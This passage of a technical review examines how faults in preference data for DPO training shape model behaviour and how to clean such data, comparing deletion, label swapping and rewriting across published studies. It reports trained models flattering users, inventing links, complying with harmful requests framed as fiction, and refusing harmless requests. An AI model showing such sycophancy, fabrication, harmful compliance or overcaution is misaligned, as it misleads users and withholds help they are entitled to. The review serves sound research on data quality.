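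The most serious finding was that models complied with harmful requests more often after DPO on Dolci. In some pairs, the user presents a harmful request as fiction, and the chosen response complies while the rejected one declines. The method also found that the trained model flattered users who proposed nonsensical physics and added more links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics. Goodfire's own summary, *Predictive Data Debugging*, also describes a group of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen responses depict the scene in detail, and the rejected ones refuse.

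Unlike the sycophancy signal, these defects are visible to anyone who reads the pairs, but the pairs are hard to find because they are rare. Groups this specific often make up about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, so a random audit of 1,000 pairs would contain about one.

Fixing the problems was harder than finding them. Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept:

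- filtering out the text that teaches it
- adding a prompt during training that asks for the behaviour, so that the model associates it with that prompt
- shifting the model's internal activity towards the concept during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it
- subtracting a score for the concept from the reward

In a test with planted data, mentions of goblins were added to the responses for 5% of prompts, and the trained model mentioned goblins in about half its answers. All four methods reduced this. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. The best method lowered the average rate for four narrower behaviours, including the physics flattery and the invented links, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links.

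The researchers also removed examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but the model still produced more of it after DPO. They found many more similar examples in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Cleaning preference pairs may therefore fail to remove a behaviour that the model has already begun to learn.

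### Tracing a behaviour back to its pairs

An earlier Goodfire method works in the other direction, from a behaviour noticed after training back to the pairs that caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applied it to OLMo 2 7B, which had begun to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

The researchers collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO but complied with afterwards. They measured the average difference in internal activity between the two answers, then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matched this average. They retrained the model after each change to the data.

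| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on the top-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove the responses of four of the 20 source models | 84% |

The same ranking method failed on sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' study. It probably worked here because many of the pairs openly rewarded harmful compliance. Removing a few sources worked better than searching for individual pairs, so the last row is useful for any pipeline that logs which model wrote each response.

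### Which stage makes models sycophantic

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict Blank and colleagues. They tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, every model already scored at least 92% of what it scored afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

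Both studies found that DPO reduced Tülu 3's tendency to abandon correct answers. They differ on how much that tendency rose in OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues measured a rise from 60.5% to 63.8%, whereas Blank and colleagues found that the rate more than doubled.

The form of the challenge may explain the difference. Blank and colleagues' main figures come from challenges that do not suggest another answer. When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards, so the rate had almost no room to rise. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, which probably work more like naming a wrong answer. If so, earlier training had already made OLMo 3 yield to specific claims, and DPO made it yield to simple expressions of doubt as well. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

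Goodfire's results fit both studies. General sycophancy was roughly unchanged after DPO on Dolci, but flattery about physics increased. A benchmark average can hide a change that affects only one kind of conversation.

Yang and colleagues also note that OLMo 3 was trained on about 17 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training. The datasets that most strongly activated its internal representation of sycophancy came from supervised fine-tuning. But models that had already gone through preference training generated much of the fine-tuning data, so preferences could have influenced it indirectly.

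To look for sycophancy in human preferences, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how strongly each response in three datasets agreed with the user. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

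They didn't train models on these pairs, which matters because Blank and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci made the model more sycophantic, even though the dataset's chosen responses agreed with users no more than the rejected ones did. A small agreement gap is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

The written standard can also push a model toward inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model with judges whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness. For 20 values selected because they seemed likely to cause trouble, training with the emphasising rubrics led to inappropriate agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the suppressing ones. With randomly selected values, emphasis sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. One rubric for social harmony included an instruction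 to reward responses that avoid correcting users even when they are wrong. A team can check its own standard for such wording before running the pipeline.

### Checks on the whole dataset

The easiest check is to tabulate which models wrote the chosen and rejected responses. If different models dominate the two sides, the team can test each model for sycophancy, refusals and other behaviours of concern, then compare the rates. When a pool contains responses from several models, Blank and colleagues weight each model's rate by the number of responses it contributed. A large ratio between the two sides' rates is a reason to rebalance the sources before training, even if every pair has passed the audit.

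Length and style need similar comparisons, and the classifier described earlier can test whether surface features predict the label. Averages over the whole dataset can hide differences that cancel out. If chosen responses are 100 words longer in medical pairs and 100 words shorter in an equal number of legal pairs, the overall difference is zero, but the model may learn to write longer medical answers and shorter legal ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by the type of claim and whether it is valid, then reweighting groups in which the labels favor agreeing with users who need correction.

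Diversity measures can show whether a rewriter has made the responses too similar. One simple measure is the effective number of openings, which is 1 divided by the probability that two random responses begin with the same phrase. Suppose a dataset has 200 equally common openings, so its effective number is 200. After rewriting, 40% of responses share one opening and the rest are spread evenly over 120 others. The effective number falls to about 6, although 121 openings remain and each response reads well on its own. The same calculation works for closing phrases or the structure of answers.

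Text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, can reveal less obvious patterns. Jürß and Liò averaged the embeddings of all the responses in a dataset, subtracted the average for clean responses to the same prompts, and listed the topics closest to the result. When the clean responses came from the same model that wrote the data, this method flagged a related topic in 97% of biased datasets, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. With clean responses from other models, the rates were 57% and 11%. People running a pipeline know which model rewrote their data, so they can use the more accurate version. The method identifies a topic but not whether the text favours or opposes it. Jürß and Liò tested it only on datasets in which every response came from a biased model.

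A trial training run can catch effects that these measurements miss. The team trains one model on the corrected pairs and another on the original pairs for the same prompts, then compares their behaviour on many different tests. Subliminal effects depend on the base model, training method and system prompt, so all three should match the planned run as closely as possible. If the two models behave differently, a third run with the labels swapped can help show whether the contrast between responses caused the difference.

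The trial must also be large enough. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on random subsets of the pairs written by the two Qwen models:

| Pairs used for training | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

A team that stopped at 10,000 pairs would see a rise of 1.8 percentage points and might dismiss it. Running the trial at two or three sizes would show that the rate was still climbing.

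## Effects on the trained model

A pipeline can delete a bad pair, swap its labels, rewrite one or both responses, or leave it alone. Leaving it alone takes no work, so the other three treatments are worthwhile only if they produce a better model. Researchers have compared deletion and swapping against no cleaning in many training runs, but they have tested rewriting much less.

### Deleting pairs and swapping labels

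Source-aware cleaning was an early attempt to choose a fix according to what was wrong with each preference pair. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight reward models to score both responses in each pair of the Helpful and Harmless dataset. In 7% of pairs, no model's scores matched the recorded label. In another 19%, the scores of only one to three models matched it. After three annotators had read a sample, the team swapped the labels in the first group, where plain mislabelling was common. The team deleted the harmlessness pairs in the second group, where both responses were often bad, and kept everything else.

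Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o compare a model trained on the revised data with one trained on the original data. GPT-4o rated the first at least as good on 77 of 100 prompts. They also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. But they tested each model on its own version of the test set, so the model that scored 83% may have had an easier test.

PrefCleanBench, the benchmark in *Clean First, Align Later*, compares 13 cleaning methods on four datasets: Helpful and Harmless, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Ten of the methods combine one of five ways of finding bad pairs with one of two ways of handling them, either deleting the pair or swapping its chosen and rejected responses. The other three only select data, for instance by keeping prompts that cover many topics. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset, first to imitate the chosen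 responses and then with DPO. A separate reward model scored the trained models' answers.

The table counts the datasets on which each treatment raised the average score above that of a model trained on the uncleaned data.

| Way of finding bad pairs | Deletion helped | Swapping helped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Reward models trained on the same dataset | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
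| Six public reward models, unanimous | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Six public reward models, majority | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| How much the prompt helps to predict each response | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Total | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Swapping labels succeeded in three cases, two of them on the Helpful and Harmless data, where Yeh and colleagues had found clear mislabelling. On other data, swapping could do serious damage. On PKU-SafeRLHF, swapping the labels that most of the six reward models disagreed with cut the average score from 6.3 to 3.2, while deleting the same pairs raised it to 8.5.

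To find out why, the researchers read 50 flagged pairs and 50 kept ones from HelpSteer2. Many flagged pairs had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, which swapping the labels can't fix. Some flagged pairs were already labeled correctly, so swapping their labels introduced errors. A wrong swap probably did extra harm in this experiment because the model had first learned to imitate whichever response was labeled chosen.

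Deletion by majority vote was the most reliable method in other settings. With eight training objectives (DPO and seven alternatives), it raised the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of objective and dataset. The worse of the two exceptions was CPO on HelpSteer2, where the score fell from 6.9 to 4.3. With DPO and five base models, it raised the score in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The score rose in all ten combinations that used Helpful and Harmless or PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of the ten that used the other two datasets, possibly because cleaning helps more when the data have more faults.

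These results do not prove that removing wrong labels caused the gains. The scorer was a reward model, like the six that voted, and may share their preferences. GPT-4o, which had no vote, rated the models trained on majority-vote data at least as good as those trained on uncleaned data on 65% to 77% of prompts. This supports the gains, but ties count as successes, so even an identical model would score above 50%.

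A simple method that ignored responses and labels also did surprisingly well. It kept the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags and had win-or-tie rates of 76% on Helpful and Harmless and 78% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 70.5% and 77% for majority voting. The benchmark doesn't include a comparison where pairs are deleted at random, so we can't tell how much of any gain comes from training on less data.

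There is also no dependable rule for how much to delete. The researchers varied the share for two methods on four datasets and put the best share at 20% to 30%, but 10% had the best average score in four of the eight cases.

### Correcting the errors that an audit finds

Song and colleagues applied their search for inverted pairs to the Helpful and Harmless training data as well as its test split. They flagged 8,500 pairs and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each with a similar pair, which confirmed 3,873 errors. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of the dataset, for the same number of steps each time.

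| Version | Pairs deleted | Labels swapped | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 0 | 0 | 160,490 |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 3,830 | 0 | 156,660 |
| Inverted labels swapped | 974 | 2,890 | 159,516 |
| Flagged pairs deleted without Gemini | 8,344 | 0 | 152,146 |

The swapped version still lost 974 pairs because Gemini judged both labels wrong in some comparisons, which left no clear way to correct them. The method keeps flagged pairs that have unusual prompts, so it deleted slightly fewer pairs than it flagged.

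The next table gives the share of test pairs in which each trained model scored the chosen response higher. The last column covers only the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed.

| Version | Original test labels | Corrected test labels | Reversed test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.83% |
| Inverted labels swapped | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.42% |
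| Flagged pairs deleted without Gemini | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.54% |

The largest gain on the corrected test set is 0.59 percentage points, or 50 of 8,486 pairs. The largest gain on the reversed pairs is larger, at 3.5 points, but that is only five pairs.

Differences between runs are nearly as large as the overall gain. A second run of the swapped version scored 68.55% on the original labels, only 0.10 points above the uncleaned model. That run used an earlier build of the training software, so chance may not explain all of the difference between the two runs. The scores of the three cleaned versions are also too close to show whether deletion or swapping is better.

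Song and colleagues therefore ran a replication with five random seeds each for the swapped and uncleaned versions. To save computing, all ten runs started from a shared checkpoint at step 1,000 and differed only in the last 254 steps. On the reversed pairs, every swapped run beat every uncleaned run, with averages of 71.9% and 68.3%. On the whole corrected test set, the averages were 69.50% and 69.35%. That difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance, although a full run might show a larger effect.

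The small overall gain likely has two causes. The confirmed errors made up only 2.4% of the data, and the other pairs largely outweighed them. The model trained on the uncleaned data had also mostly learned the opposite of the bad labels, agreeing with the recorded label on 41% of the confirmed errors, compared with 71% of a clean sample.

The cleaning also left most of the errors in place. When Gemini checked randomly chosen pairs, it judged 14.9% of them faulty. If that rate is right, the whole dataset contains about 24,000 faulty pairs, and the cleaning dealt with roughly a sixth of them. The experiment can't show what a more complete correction would achieve.

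Deleting all flagged pairs, including 4,969 that Gemini had judged consistent in a second check, caused no visible loss in accuracy. A team with a large dataset may therefore not need this costly second check before deletion. But all these figures measure how well a model ranks existing responses, and a model that ranks slightly better does not necessarily write better answers.

### When the gap matters more than the quality

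*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a model can improve by training on pairs of responses worse than its own, as long as the chosen response in each pair is better than the rejected one. This casts doubt on the idea that better responses make better training data.

The first test used bold section headings because they are easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to prefer more headings and went far beyond the number in either response. Reversing the pairs lowered the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

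They then applied the idea to general ability. Starting from Tülu 3 before its preference training, they took all chosen responses from one small model and all rejected responses from an even smaller one. Tülu 3's own preference data came from much stronger models, and GPT-4o judged the responses.

| Preference data | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
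| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | 63.0 |

Training on the best small-model dataset worked as well as training on Tülu 3's own data, although GPT-4o rated the small-model dataset's chosen responses lower (3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44). The trained model also scored well above the model that wrote those responses, which scored 57.5.

Correcting the labels did not raise the average either. Geng and colleagues always labelled the larger model's response as chosen, and GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of these labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. The original labels were apparently right often enough. GPT-4o's labels did, however, raise the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 57.7 to 62.4.

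The size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered more. Across 21 datasets, each pairing responses from two sizes of Qwen 2.5, the trained model's scores rose with the average gap in GPT-4o's ratings until it reached about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Two of the datasets left the model worse than it was without preference training. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both chosen and rejected responses became less probable during training, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid good behaviour that appeared in the rejected responses.

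*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected responses worse helps little once the contrast is sufficient. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Tülu model on datasets of equal size, with responses rated from 0 to 9. They kept the distribution of score gaps between chosen and rejected responses the same. The model's results were 9.35 points higher when it was trained on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 than on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less.

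These findings may be compatible. Geng and colleagues also found that very weak chosen responses limited the gain, but that improving the chosen responses helped less once they were as good as the output of the model being trained. The low-rated responses in He and colleagues' test may have been below that level. Neither team tested this explanation.

A correction pipeline can improve both responses in a pair but leave too little difference between them. Suppose rewriting improves every response in a dataset, raising the average rating of the chosen responses from 3.8 to 4.6 out of 5 and that of the rejected ones from 3.0 to 4.3. Every pair may pass the QC model, but the gap between the averages has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, gaps that small usually produced smaller gains. Training could even harm the model if both responses are now much better than its own.

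Rewriting only the chosen response would preserve the gap between the two responses, but the model might then learn to recognise their source instead of their quality. He and colleagues suspect this happened when they took chosen and rejected responses from different sources. With every chosen response from other models and every rejected one from the model in training, the model averaged 15.9 on three benchmarks, below its score of 16.9 before any preference training. The opposite arrangement gave 23.4, and using both kinds of source on both sides gave 29.4.

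Passing both responses through the same rewriter, as recommended earlier, is safer if the rejected response keeps its fault. The team can check this by having one judge rate a sample of pairs before and after rewriting, to see whether the gap between the two responses' ratings remains. A wider gap is not always better. In He and colleagues' tests, pairs rated two or three points apart gave results 5.4 points higher than pairs rated four or more apart. The best gap will depend on the rating scale and the model.

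A large gap can also improve benchmark scores while teaching the model unwanted behavior that the scores don't reveal. OLMo 3's developers used this recipe for part of Dolci, the dataset that made the model more sycophantic. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a set of slides about that work, lists several problems, including models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and a model that did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use. The slides mention length bias as a cause.

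### What strict selection leaves behind

Filtering can change the contrast between chosen and rejected responses without editing any text. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that estimate how much each training pair helps a model on a chosen subject, then keep the highest-scoring pairs. They used 155,577 human preferences and trained small reward models to judge answers in science, mathematics and coding.

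In the full dataset, the chosen response was the shorter one in 40.3% of pairs. The table shows how this share changed when the researchers kept only the top 10% of pairs. It also gives the loss on test pairs, where guessing at random would give a loss of 0.69.

| Selection method | Chosen response shorter, top 10% | Test loss, top 10% | Test loss, top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 45.3% | 1.02 | 0.62 |
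| Influence functions | 57.2% | 1.76 | 0.63 |
| TracIn | 80.6% | 1.74 | 0.64 |

In four out of five pairs selected with TracIn, the preferred response was the shorter one. A random 10% of the data had almost the same length pattern as the full dataset, so the selection caused the skew. Driss and colleagues suggest that the skew taught the reward models to use length as a shortcut, but they did not test this. Length can't be the full explanation, because influence functions produced a much smaller skew than TracIn but a slightly higher loss. Overfitting may also have contributed, because the researchers repeated the kept pairs to fill the usual number of training steps.

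These methods differ from a QC model that checks pairs against a written standard, and few pipelines would discard 90% of their data. But any filter can favour one length or style, so a team should repeat its length checks after filtering.

Driss and colleagues kept every pair and learned how much weight to give each one, which reduced test loss to 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best selection method. Their method needs a set of trusted preferences to guide the weights, but it avoids having to decide whether to keep or discard each doubtful pair.

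### The evidence on rewriting

CLAIR's revised pairs improved a model, but its researchers did not start with faulty pairs or compare revision with deletion and swapping.

A student project at Stanford, Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, comes closer to repairing existing text. It followed up an attempt to use Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B. That attempt made the model safer, but the model ended up repeating emojis and closing pleasantries until it ran out of space. Its training data contained similar repetitions.

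Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to clean the model's self-revisions before the first stage of training, and then both responses in each new preference pair. The instructions allowed it to remove repetition, emojis and broken fragments, but not to add content or turn a refusal into an answer. GPT-4o picked the better response in each pair, which produced 9,844 pairs for DPO.

Training ran smoothly. The share of pairs in which the model scored the chosen response higher rose from 32% to 68%, and the variety of its predictions fell only slightly. Zhang interprets this as evidence that cleaning prevented the collapse. The project shows that this kind of cleaning is practical, but it doesn't show that it works, because it reports no test of the finished model's answers and no run of its own on uncleaned data. DPO usually raises agreement with its training labels, and smooth training curves don't show whether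 the model still repeats itself.

Even accurate corrections may not undo what earlier training has taught, as in Goodfire's fan-fiction test.

### A fair test of the whole chain

None of these studies compares all four treatments on the same faulty pairs. A fair test would use one dataset and one set of flagged pairs, and vary only how those pairs are treated. Suppose the dataset has 100,000 pairs, a check flags 20,000 of them, and a reserve holds extra pairs from the same source. Every version below ends with 100,000 pairs.

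| Version | What happens to the 20,000 flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | They stay as they are |
| Deletion | Unflagged pairs from the reserve replace them |
| Swapping | The labels change places |
| Neutral rewrite | The rewriter rephrases both responses without correcting anything |
| Full chain | They go through rewriting, repair and QC, and reserve pairs replace any that fail |
| Equal spending | The chain's budget pays for new pairs, and the best 20,000 replace them |

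The neutral rewrite is important because a strong rewriter can improve a smaller model just by supplying well-written text. If the full chain beats the unchanged data but not the neutral rewrite, the corrections did not cause the gain. The comparison with deletion shows whether repairing a faulty pair is better than replacing it.

The last version tests whether the chain is worth its cost. Its budget should equal the chain's total cost, including failed repairs, audits and people's time. The team could spend it on new responses from a strong model or on human labels. Deletion and swapping are cheaper than the full chain, so they could be better value even if the chain produces a slightly better model.

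All versions should train for the same number of steps, with equal effort spent tuning settings such as the learning rate. The team should start from the checkpoint it plans to use, because a result from one checkpoint may not apply to another. Geng and Lambert describe a case in which the weaker of two checkpoints performed much better than the other after DPO.

Each version also needs several runs. Song and colleagues' two runs of the swapped version differed by 0.41 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.3, though two runs give only a rough estimate. With that much variation, detecting a true gain of 0.5 points 80% of the time would take about six runs per version, and detecting a gain of 0.3 points would take about 16.

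For the final comparison, every model should answer the same new prompts, and people who don't know which model wrote each answer should judge the answers against the written standard. A judge model that had no part in the pipeline can extend the comparison to more prompts. The comparison should also cover behaviour that the standard does not mention, such as sycophancy, unnecessary refusals and answer length, because a correction can improve one trait while making another worse.
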